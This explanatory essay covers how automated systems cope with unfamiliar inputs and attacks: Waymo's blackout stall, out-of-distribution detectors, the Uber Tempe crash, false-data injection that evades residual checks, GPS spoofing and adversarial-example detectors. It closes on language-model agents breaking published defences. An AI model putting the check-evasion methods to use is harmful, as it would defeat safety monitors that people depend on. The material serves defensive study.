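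The cars stood still while they waited. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 were stuck for at least two minutes, and that Waymo had 70 remote operators for a nationwide fleet of about 3,000. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing, adds that at least three cars obstructed emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

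When cars share a pool of operators, an event that confuses every car can also leave each car waiting for help. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars are on the road and 70 operators each answer one request a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive every minute and the operators have time to spare. If a blackout makes each car ask after every five minutes of driving, 200 requests arrive every minute at first. The backlog grows until about 650 cars are standing still, each for about nine minutes.

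Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That is fair for the traffic lights, since the cars had a correct rule for them. But what a car does while it waits is also a design choice, and stopping in traffic is a poor safe mode. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith cites the cars that stopped in intersections and traffic lanes as a reason for the industry's automated driving standard to set a minimum for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". This is the state a car should reach when it cannot continue.

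Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is sensible, because a car can then treat a dark signal as a likely effect of the power cut and send operators fewer requests. But it only helps in emergencies that someone has identified and reported to the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that driverless cars can cope with an earthquake.

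## Can a learned system tell when its inputs are unlike its training data?

A learned system can often recognise inputs that look very different from its training data, but it misses many other unfamiliar ones and raises false alarms about inputs it would have handled correctly. The driverless taxis in San Francisco at least had a rule for dark traffic lights. A neural network, a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, may have no suitable rule for a situation missing from its examples, but it produces an answer anyway. A difference between a system's training inputs and those it now receives is called a *distribution shift*. Trying to detect unfamiliar inputs is called *out-of-distribution detection*.

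### Why a network can be confident about something new

Suppose engineers train a network only on photos of cats and dogs, then show it an airplane. The network converts the photo into a list of numbers called *features*, which measure whatever patterns helped it separate cats from dogs. Its last layer combines the features into one score for each class, called a *logit*, and a formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

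p(c) = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_k)

Here f_c is the logit for class c, and the sum runs over all the classes. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the network has to divide that total between "cat" and "dog" even when the image shows an airplane. With two classes, the result depends only on the difference between the logits. If the airplane's logits are 4 for dog and 0 for cat, the network gives "dog" a probability of 98.2%. This figure measures how much better "dog" fits than "cat", even if both fit badly.

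Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, pointing out that an airplane may happen to have a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats, and that training on cats and dogs gives the network no reason to learn what sets airplanes apart. Confidence can rise as inputs get stranger. If another object shows the dog-like feature twice as strongly, the difference between the logits may double to 8, raising the probability to 99.97%.

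### What has changed: the appearance, the rule or the class?

An input can be unfamiliar without being a problem, and a familiar-looking input can have a new correct answer.

| What changed | Example | Does the input look unusual? | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the appearance | The cats and dogs are now in night-time photos | Yes | Answer, if the network still gets such photos right |
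| The rule | A drone has learned that a green light marks a free landing pad, but the operator now uses green for occupied pads | No | Learn the new rule |
| The class | The photo shows an airplane | Usually | Decline to choose a class |

Researchers call a change in the inputs' appearance *covariate shift* and the arrival of a new class *semantic shift*. A system makes a false rejection when it discards a night-time photo that the network would have labelled correctly.

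A detector that examines only the inputs cannot detect a change in the rule, because the green light looks the same as before. The drone has to learn of the change from outcomes, such as finding other drones on pads it expected to be free, or from a message about the new rule. Language models have a similar problem, because events after training may change the answer to an old question.

### How the main detectors work

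Most detectors calculate a score for each input and compare it with a limit. The simplest score is the *highest class probability*, max p(c). If the limit is 90%, the system rejects any photo that scores lower, but it would accept the airplane at 98.2%.

The *energy score* uses information that softmax throws away:

E = −log Σ exp(f_k)

Suppose a real dog produces logits of 10 and 6, while the airplane produces 4 and 0. Both differences are 4, so the network assigns 98.2% confidence to each prediction. But the energy is about −10 for the dog and −4 for the airplane. Lower energy counts as more familiar, so a threshold between the two values would reject only the airplane. This method fails when an unfamiliar object produces a large logit, as the object with the doubled feature would.

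A third method measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data. For each class, engineers calculate the average features μ_c and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

d² = min over c of (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

where e is the input's list of features. This has the same form as the gate in a Kalman filter. With a single feature, it becomes (e − μ_c)²/σ², which corresponds to r²/S, and with several readings the filter's gate is rᵀS⁻¹r. If a feature averages 10 for dogs with a standard deviation of 2, a photo that scores 16 is three standard deviations away and d² is 9.

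A filter predicts what its sensor should read now, while a distance score measures only how close the input is to the training data. Suppose a lander is at 9 km, but its camera is stuck on a sharp picture of the ground from 100 m up. The picture may be so close to the training data that the distance score accepts it. A filter that predicts the view from 9 km could reject it.

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting points. Its members should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree elsewhere. The usual measure of disagreement is

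H(average of p) − average of H(p), with H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

H is the entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. If one network gives "dog" 90% and another gives "cat" 90%, the average is 50:50 and has an entropy of 1. Each network's own entropy is 0.47, so the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If both networks give 50:50, the disagreement is 0, which suggests a photo that is ambiguous but not new. The disagreement is also close to 0 if both networks are 98% sure that an airplane is a dog, a mistake that networks trained on the same photos can easily share.

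### Conformal prediction and its assumption

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. One common version works as follows:

1. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. For each one, they calculate s = 1 − p(correct class).
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
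4. For a new input, the system lists every class with 1 − p(c) ≤ q.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.7, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. Over many inputs, at least 90% of the lists will include the correct class even if the network is poor, though a poor network will produce longer lists.

The guarantee requires the new input and the set-aside examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. This holds if they all come independently from the same source. A distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee can fail when the agent most needs it. The list for the airplane, for example, would contain only "dog".

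Engineers can also apply the method to a score that measures how unfamiliar an input is. They count how many of the n examples score at least as high as the new input, add one, and divide by n + 1. If they reject every input whose result is 5% or less, they discard at most 5% of familiar inputs on average, whichever score they use. The method does not guarantee any limit on how many unfamiliar inputs they accept.

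### How well do they work?

Researchers often report a detector's *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can give encouraging results on small test sets. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares detectors on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. OpenMax, an older detector that adds an "unknown" option to a network's output, averaged an AUROC of 0.89 across six unfamiliar collections. It did slightly worse on photos of other kinds of objects (0.87) than on handwritten digits (0.91), which look nothing like CIFAR-10. The paper describes its own newer method as steady on average but not the best on every collection.

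Larger tests are less encouraging. Li and colleagues examined 14 networks for ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes. They set each detector's limit to accept 95% of familiar images. Detectors based on logits, including the highest probability and the energy score, also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

A detector that catches about 40% of unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects about 5% of familiar ones is of little use when unfamiliar images are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 images were unfamiliar, it would catch about 4 of them and reject about 50 familiar images. Fewer than one in ten of the images it rejected would be unfamiliar.

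Agents that control a machine also have to notice changes in how the machine responds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, mostly using recorded or live runs of LunarLander, a simulated Moon landing. The agent had learned to land by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Corrupted observations were fairly easy to detect. The best detector for a stuck actuator was one that measures how common the craft's current state is. PEDM was the strongest detector for changes in the craft's dynamics, but there was a tradeoff with detection time. Delayed observations were harder to assess, perhaps because each delayed reading is a normal one that arrives late. No detector was best for every anomaly, and these are initial results from one simulated task.

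### Unfamiliar, uncertain or wrong?

Li and colleagues argue that small improvements can't fix these detectors because they don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a probability measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose.

Their experiments show that a network's features and its uncertainty can both be poor guides to whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Familiar inputs can also look unfamiliar. Networks were rightly unsure how to label ordinary ImageNet photos that contain several objects, so their uncertainty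 separated these photos from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

An agent usually also needs to know whether its output is likely to be wrong. If a detector flags a photo of several familiar objects as unfamiliar, that is a false alarm, but the warning may still be useful if the network often mislabels such photos. A detector can therefore do badly in tests of spotting unfamiliar inputs and still help an agent avoid mistakes.

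Failing to detect unfamiliar inputs is more worrying in some cases than in others. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty-based detectors on a language model that judges, with 96.3% accuracy, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When set to accept 95% of familiar examples, the detectors also accepted more than 95% of examples from a second collection, SNLI, so they could not tell the two apart. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its examples does no harm if the model still answers them correctly. The detectors also accepted more than 92% of examples from QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Accepting these is more worrying because the model's three labels do not fit that task.

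The usual remedies have drawbacks of their own:

- **Training on strange examples.** Engineers can train a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with an altered appearance.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
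- **Using an ensemble.** With more photos of cats and dogs, the members agree more closely everywhere, including on airplanes. More familiar data can therefore make disagreement a worse sign of unfamiliar inputs.
- **Training larger networks on more varied data.** This helps the most consistently. To estimate how much error remains, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the largest network, it fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test. That classifier could only draw straight boundaries, so a more flexible one might do better.

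### Can any method detect the unknown?

A system can also model the familiar inputs themselves and reject improbable ones, but this can fail even when the model is perfect. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model gives −2 and +2 the same probability, so the system must accept both or reject both. But if both kinds of input are equally common, −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar, while +2 is about 7 times more likely to be unfamiliar.

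To tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, the agent needs a likelihood ratio, as it did when weighing a real event against a sensor fault. Calculating the ratio requires knowing how often unfamiliar inputs produce each value, but by definition the designers have seen few or no such inputs. If unfamiliar inputs could be anything, any detector that accepts some inputs could accept unfamiliar ones too, and a detector that avoided this by rejecting everything would be useless.

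In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) find a condition that any learnable detection problem must satisfy, and use it to prove that in several settings no method can learn to detect unknown classes reliably. They note that some of the theorems' assumptions may not hold in practice, and they also provide theoretical support for some existing detectors.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, respond that the theory is much more pessimistic than experience with these detectors. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every case, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the amount can depend on the case. Several problems that are not uniformly learnable are non-uniformly learnable, and the paper gives algorithms for them. These results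 are reassuring about what can be learned eventually, but less so for an engineer who has to decide whether the data collected so far are enough.

A designer has to make assumptions about what the unknown inputs will be like. These assumptions are reasonable for a camera affected mostly by fog, glare and dirt, but much less so when someone crafts the inputs to deceive the system.

### Tempe, 2018: an unknown object that "stood still"

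On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the NTSB found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber's design did not allow for jaywalkers. The investigators list these changes:

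| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
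| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Together, those positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road, whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or a person.

The software also had a label, "other", for objects that fitted no known class, and used it several times. But it treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Recognising that an object is unknown helps only if the system responds suitably, for example by allowing for more kinds of movement than it would for a familiar object.

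The car had time to stop. At 44.6 mph, braking within the software's normal limits would have taken about 42 m, and 2.6 seconds before the impact the car was still about 48 m away. (These distances are calculated from the speeds and limits in the NTSB's report, and ignore any delay in the brakes.)

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop within those limits. It then delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the report does not record how many followed sudden braking.

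But the delay used up most of the remaining time. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 m to stop from its speed when the delay began, and it had about 22 m left. The brakes would have needed a moment to take hold, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than 39 mph. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown instead.

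The design relied on the operator as the main safeguard but did not alert her when the delay began. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the impact. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

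Uber then changed the software to keep an object's track when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. The company told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The engineers already knew about this case, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle the next object it fails to recognise.

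### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

EASA's approach starts from the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a camera that helps land an aircraft, this might cover visibility, the Sun's angle, the slope of the approach and the type of runway. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, the certification guidance requires a system to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the distribution of the training data.

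Before that, the developer has to show that the evidence covers the whole domain without critical gaps (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*). This is hard because ten conditions with five levels each already give almost 10 million combinations. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another, and developers should collect data for any change in the domain.

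These demands are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular fields of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

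The agency says more about what developers must show than about how to show it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how a developer will detect and manage declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It does not prescribe a detector or an acceptable rate of missed alarms. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the agency's framework for giving developers only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operations into evidence about a network. But prescribing a detector now would probably be a mistake, because detectors perform so unevenly.

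Monitoring physical conditions is easier than judging whether a network's features look strange, because engineers can measure visibility or speed directly. But this monitoring would not have helped in Tempe. The car was travelling in dry weather, within its speed limit, on a mapped route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, so it met every condition of its domain.

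## Can consistency checks catch an attacker who knows them?

Consistency checks catch careless attackers and slow down careful ones, but they fail against an attacker who controls enough readings to keep them all consistent.

Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker looks for the most harmful reading that will still pass the check. In the first example of a gate, a limit of 200 m let through 31% of wrong readings. An attacker who knows the limit can get every reading through by keeping it within 200 m of the prediction. Failure rates measured on broken sensors are therefore of little use for judging an attack. The designer needs to know how much harm one undetected reading can do, and how often the attacker can repeat it.

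### A drift that stays inside the gate

The altimeter filter described earlier had a gate of about 32 m, and each accepted reading moved its estimate by nearly a tenth of the residual. Suppose a forger controls the altimeter and can work out what the filter will predict. The table shows the resulting error in the estimated altitude, ignoring noise.

| What the forger does | After 10 cycles | After 100 cycles | After 1,000 cycles |
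|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 300 m at once | 0 m (rejected) | 0 m | 0 m |
| Keeps each reading 30 m above the prediction | 29 m | 285 m | 2.9 km |
| Keeps each reading 6 m above the prediction | 6 m | 57 m | 570 m |

The second strategy works because each prediction starts from an altitude estimate that the last forged reading has already raised, so the residual never grows.

The forgery does leave a trace. Residuals from genuine readings scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 10.5 m, so a long run near +30 m would be very unlikely. The designer can add a check on the average of the last 25 residuals. For genuine readings, this average has a standard deviation of about 2.1 m, so a three-standard-deviation limit is 6.3 m. The forger must then use the third strategy, which is five times slower but still has no upper limit. Averaging over more readings slows the forger further but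 also delays the detection of ordinary faults.

Slowing the drift may be enough for a lander that needs its altimeter for only a few minutes. A craft that flies for hours needs a second source that the forger cannot reach. If the lander had another such altimeter and allowed the two to differ by up to 100 m, the forger could not push the first one's reading much more than 100 m off without setting off an alarm.

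### False data that leave no residual

An attacker who controls several sensors does not need to introduce errors slowly to avoid detection. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that false data can change an estimate by any amount without changing the residuals, provided the data fit the system's equations.

Suppose a substation receives power over two lines. One meter measures each line and a third measures the total, so the first two readings should add up to the third. These numbers are invented:

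| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Total | Line 1 + line 2 − total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 41 MW | 60 MW | 99 MW | 2 MW |
| Attacker raises one meter | 51 MW | 60 MW | 99 MW | 12 MW |
| Attacker raises two meters | 51 MW | 60 MW | 109 MW | 2 MW |

The untampered readings disagree by 2 MW because meters have small errors. If an attacker raises one meter's reading by 10 MW, the mismatch becomes obvious, but raising the total by the same amount returns it to exactly 2 MW.

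The general proof is short. A control centre models its readings as z = Hx + e, where x is the state of the grid, H converts it into readings as in a Kalman filter, and e is the meters' error. It calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large. Now let the attacker choose any false change c to the state and add Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

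(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the old residual. If the honest readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, whatever the limit.

With m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find such a change. In the example, any two of the three meters are enough. On a real grid, an attacker may need far fewer meters than this formula gives. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to alter only 10 to give one chosen quantity a false value of their choice.

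The attacker does need to know the grid's current layout. Power companies normally keep this information inside their control centres, and the layout changes with maintenance and breakdowns. Many meters are also behind locked doors. The proof assumes a simplified, linear model of power flow that becomes inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something odd. But an attacker who cannot match the equations exactly can still hide a smaller change within the error the check tolerates.

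The same algebra shows that if the company secures any two of the substation's three meters, the attacker can't use the third to change the estimate without increasing the mismatch. Securing a few well-chosen meters can therefore be more effective than tightening the limit on all of them.

### When the true state can still be recovered

An estimator can sometimes work out the true state even though some of its sensors are lying. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found the exact condition for a system whose state follows known linear equations:

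x(t+1) = A x(t)  and  y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the list of readings from p sensors at time t, A describes how the state changes, and C converts the state into readings. The attack e(t) is zero for every uncompromised sensor and can take any value for the others.

An estimator that has T rounds of readings can recover the state despite any q corrupted sensors if, and only if, every non-zero z satisfies

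|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

where the exponent in the last term is T − 1. The vector z is the difference between two possible starting states, and supp lists the sensors that would read differently in the two cases. In words, any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation.

The factor of two comes from a tie. Suppose two states produce different readings on only two sensors, and the attacker controls one of those sensors. The attacker makes it read as it would in the false state. One sensor now supports the true state, one supports the false state, and the rest are compatible with both.

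The corrupted sensors must therefore be fewer than half, so an estimator can tolerate at most one in three or two in five. (Tolerating Byzantine faults takes more units because several computers must also agree with each other, whereas here one estimator sees every reading.) The sensors don't have to measure the same quantity, since the equations connect a speed now to an altitude later. Fawzi and colleagues prove that "almost all" systems can tolerate this maximum number of corrupted sensors.

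That phrase makes the result sound more useful than it is. Technically, it means that a system with randomly chosen numbers in A and C is certain to reach the maximum. Engineers do not choose these numbers at random, and real matrices contain many zeros because most sensors measure only one or two things.

Suppose a lander descending at a steady speed has one altimeter and four speed sensors. Only the altimeter's readings differ between two descents at the same speed but different altitudes. An attacker who corrupts the altimeter can therefore make the lander's altitude impossible to recover, even though the other four sensors are uncorrupted. With three altimeters and two speed sensors, the lander could tolerate one corrupted sensor of either kind, but not any two.

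The power grid fails the condition even more clearly. In the 1,122-meter test grid, Liu and colleagues also found a consistent false pattern that changes the readings of no more than four meters. The grid therefore has two states that differ on at most four readings. By Fawzi and colleagues' condition, a single set of readings can guarantee recovery from at most one corrupted meter, far fewer than half of the total, which is 561.

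Other assumptions are also hard to meet, namely that the model has no noise, that its equations are exactly right, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Checking the condition for p sensors can mean testing 2ᵖ combinations, which is about a million for 20 sensors. The best estimator looks for the state that implies the fewest corrupted sensors, which also becomes impractical for large systems. A faster version minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead, but it may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors.

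Counting sensors is also misleading when one attacker can reach several of them at once. If an aircraft has three satellite-navigation receivers, one transmitter can deceive all of them, so a majority vote among them does not protect against forged signals.

### Forged satellite signals

Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach an aircraft. *Jamming* drowns them out, so the receiver reports that it has lost its position. Spoofing makes the aircraft's systems treat a false position as valid. For this reason, a speaker quoted by NBAA (2024), the American business aviation association, considers spoofing a far greater concern than jamming.

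The airline association IATA (2026) says that reports of spoofing rose 193% from 2023 to 2025, and reports of jamming rose 67%. EASA (2026) lists 43 regions of airspace affected by jamming or spoofing in the week to 25 November 2026, including regions around Ankara, Warsaw, Helsinki, Delhi and Bangkok.

Reports understate the problem, and they may also distort the comparison between jamming and spoofing. EASA's guidance lets airlines skip reports of harmless jamming but asks them to report all spoofing. Flight recorders give a fuller count. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counts about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in 30.7 million flights since August 2021. The rate rose from 28 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 57 in 2025. These figures cover only lost signals, and IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing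 in the same data. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a report by the UN's civil aviation agency that counted only 0.77 reported events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024, with 10,497 spoofing events in total. The regions and definitions differ, but crews probably report only a small share of what happens.

Most GPS spoofing is not aimed at airliners. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, attributes nearly all spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts and reports no case of a deliberate attack on a particular civil aircraft. It estimates that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in the summer of 2024. The spoofers had no reason to tailor their signals to an airliner's consistency checks, but the signals still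 caused serious trouble. These incidents are therefore little evidence of how well the checks would withstand an attacker who designed signals to pass them.

Jamming often comes before spoofing and makes a false position easier to accept, whether or not the forgers intend this. During the jamming, a navigation filter has no satellite readings, so its gate may widen enough to accept a false position that it would have rejected earlier.

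### "Pull up"

The most dangerous effect is on the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns the crew to pull up if the ground ahead is too high. A forged position makes the system check the wrong part of the map, so it may warn of terrain that isn't there or fail to warn of a real mountain ahead. IATA lists both effects.

OPSGROUP calls the number of false alerts "astounding", and the system may keep malfunctioning after the genuine signal returns. A receiver can look normal to the crew while it still holds false data. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

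According to slides from the FAA, the American regulator, crews can either ignore the alert or fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre. Nobody can mute the spoken warnings. Crews who obey a false alert may climb steeply without clearance, and EASA asks airlines to report these climbs. Ignoring many false alerts may lead crews to ignore a true one. OPSGROUP describes an "increasing normalization of risk" and fears that it could undo decades of progress in preventing crews from flying working aircraft into the ground.

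False alerts make every alert less credible. In an invented example, 2 flights in 10 million are really about to hit terrain and false alerts normally occur on 1 flight in 10,000, so about 1 alert in 500 is genuine. If spoofing raises false alerts to 1 flight in 100, only about 1 alert in 50,000 is genuine. Telling crews to take every alert seriously doesn't settle whether they should obey, because that depends on how much harm a needless climb does. Obeying is still better if the climb does a millionth as much harm as a crash, but not if it does a ten-thousandth as much, as it might in crowded airspace.

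Altitude is a more useful check because most airliners cruise higher than any mountain. A terrain alert at cruising altitude is therefore almost certainly false, and OPSGROUP advises crews to switch off the forward-looking alerts there if their approved procedures allow it. The crew must remember to switch them back on for the descent, when the receiver may still be giving a false position.

### Defences for aircraft

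A transmitter can't forge the readings of an aircraft's inertial system. A satellite position that jumps by 50 miles while the inertial position moves smoothly is plainly false. But inertial positions drift, so the comparison has to allow for a growing gap. If the allowance is one nautical mile per hour, a forger could pull the satellite position away at that speed without raising an alarm.

Many aircraft also use GPS to correct inertial drift, which can make the inertial position depend on the signal it is meant to check. Hitomi's Sun check lacked independence in the same way. EASA lists deviations in combined GPS and inertial positions among the symptoms of spoofing. OPSGROUP therefore advises crews to deselect the combined mode where their aircraft has one, and to stop GPS from feeding the flight management computer. These steps protect the computer's position but not the terrain warning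 or the weather radar.

Airspeed gives another check, because wind accounts for the difference between an aircraft's speed through the air and its speed over the ground. If the airspeed is 450 knots and the satellite receiver shows a ground speed of 100 knots, the headwind would have to be 350 knots, which is not credible.

Radio beacons on the ground provide positions that do not depend on satellites. A VOR beacon gives the aircraft's direction from the beacon, and a DME beacon gives its distance. An attacker could forge these signals too, but would need more equipment and would have to keep all the false signals consistent. IATA also wants air traffic control to compare each aircraft's pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude and warn the crew by radio. That check uses no satellite data, so it still works when the onboard warning system has failed.

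*Signal authentication* lets a receiver test whether a message came from a real satellite. Europe's Galileo system has offered it since 2025. Each satellite sends a code with its data and reveals the key only later, so a forger cannot compute a valid code in time. This protects the message's content but not the signals' arrival times, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. Airliners can't yet use Galileo's authentication because GPS is the only satellite system authorised for commercial passenger aircraft, according to RNT Foundation's *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference* (2026).

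Better equipment will take years. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue and says that technical fixes for every aircraft type are impossible in the short term. For at least the next three years, the plan relies mainly on procedures, including common rules for false terrain alerts, and on keeping enough ground beacons. A new standard for receivers that use several satellite systems will require them to recover once they leave the affected area. Another group has just begun to evaluate antennas with several elements, which can suppress signals from an unwanted direction. In the United States, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, finds that the FAA has not finished assessing the risks from spoofing and jamming and how to reduce them.

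### Detectors for manipulated images

An attacker can also make a neural network give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's output, then changes many pixels slightly in whichever direction makes the wrong answer more likely.

One defence is a second program that looks for signs of tampering. Early detectors did well against existing attacks because those attacks were designed to fool only the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined. They mainly searched for a change that fooled both the classifier and the detector, as the altimeter forger looks for a harmful reading that also passes the gate.

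Later designers knew they had to test their defences against attackers who adapt, but often did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the designers had tried such tests.

A theorem explains why progress on detectors is hard. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector that works against changes of size up to ε would yield a classifier that resists changes of size up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker changes a photo by at most ε/2. The defender searches all images within ε/2 of the altered photo for one that the detector accepts. The original photo is among them, so the search succeeds. Any accepted image is within ε of the original, so by assumption the system labels it correctly.

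The search would take far too long to run, but the theorem is useful for testing claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to thirteen published detectors, and for eleven of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Robust classifiers have improved only gradually since. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best, which labels about 74% of small test photos correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 3% of its range. A claim in 2026 to detect nearly all changes of twice that size therefore implies a classifier that beats 74% by a wide margin.

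Attacks are also becoming easier to automate. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues asked language-model agents to break published defences without human help. The agents broke up to 21% of defences that came with real research code, and up to 75% of simplified versions written for teaching. They used models from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. Designers can no longer assume a defence is safe just because few people have the skill to break it.

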